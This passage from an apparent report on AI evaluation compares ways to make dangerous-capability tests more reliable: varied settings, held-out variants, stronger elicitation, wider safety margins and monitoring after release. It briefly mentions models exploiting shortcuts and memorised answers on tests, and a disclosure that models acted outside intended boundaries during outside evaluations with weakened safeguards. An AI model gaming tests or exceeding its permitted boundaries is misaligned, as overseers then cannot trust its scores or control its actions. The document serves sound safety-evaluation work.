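| Varied settings | Several times as much testing | Unusual results from a single setting | Conditions that none of the tests include |
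| Held-out variants | Writing new tests and keeping them secret | Memorised answers and shortcuts | New tools, users or defenders |
| Stronger elicitation | Expert time, computing power and secure facilities | Underestimating what a misuser could achieve | Techniques invented later |
| Wider margins | Delays and safeguards for models that may be harmless | Moderate errors of any kind | Errors larger than the margin |
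| Monitoring after release | Staff, and some loss of users' privacy | Wrong guesses about how people use the model | Harm done before anyone notices |

Varied test settings are most useful when they differ from each other in ways that a deployment might differ from the test. Testing a hacking model on five similar networks without defenders gives less information than testing it on two networks, one with defenders and one without. Running older models in the new settings adds to the cost, but they are often cheaper to run, and evaluators can reuse the results for every later model.

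Held-out variants are tests that developers haven't seen and can't train their models on. They take fairly little work to make, and a variant that removes a suspected shortcut, as the altered Pong did, can show whether a model has the intended skill. They stop being useful once developers start tuning models to them, so testers need a supply of new ones. Scores can also drop for reasons other than a missing skill. Accuracy fell on the rebuilt ImageNet test, for example, mainly because its pictures were slightly harder.

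Stronger elicitation is the most direct way to address the misuser's choice of setting. Kaur shows that it can also gather evidence efficiently. Suppose an expert team can get harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones. One failed attempt by the team would cut the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of nine. If dangerous models produced harmful output on 1 prompt in 1,000 and safe ones on 1 in 2,000, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without any harmful output to provide as much evidence.

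Testing a model with its safeguards removed and tools added can itself be dangerous. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had acted outside the intended boundaries during two outside partners' evaluations, some of which had weakened safeguards. Such tests therefore need better containment, which makes them slower and more expensive.

Widening the margin requires no extra testing, but the margin may have to be very wide. In the worked example, a model tested in one setting would have to score about 20% or less to have at most a 5% chance of exceeding 50% in another. That limit rises to 27% if the score is averaged over five settings, and to 31% if the model is tested in one setting but older models show that the deployment is no easier than the test. Better testing can thus replace part of the margin, and a narrower margin holds back fewer models that would have been safe.

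Margins also shrink as models improve. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking challenges in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later. At that pace, new models would close a 20-point margin in about five weeks. This is a reason to retest each new model instead of relying on its predecessor's result.

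Of these remedies, only monitoring after release observes the actual deployment. OpenAI considers it better than pre-release tests for detecting harmful manipulation, which depends heavily on how people use the model. Monitoring works best when the developer runs the model on its own servers and can restrict access quickly. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't take the model back or see most of what they do with it, so pre-release tests have to be more thorough and safety margins wider.
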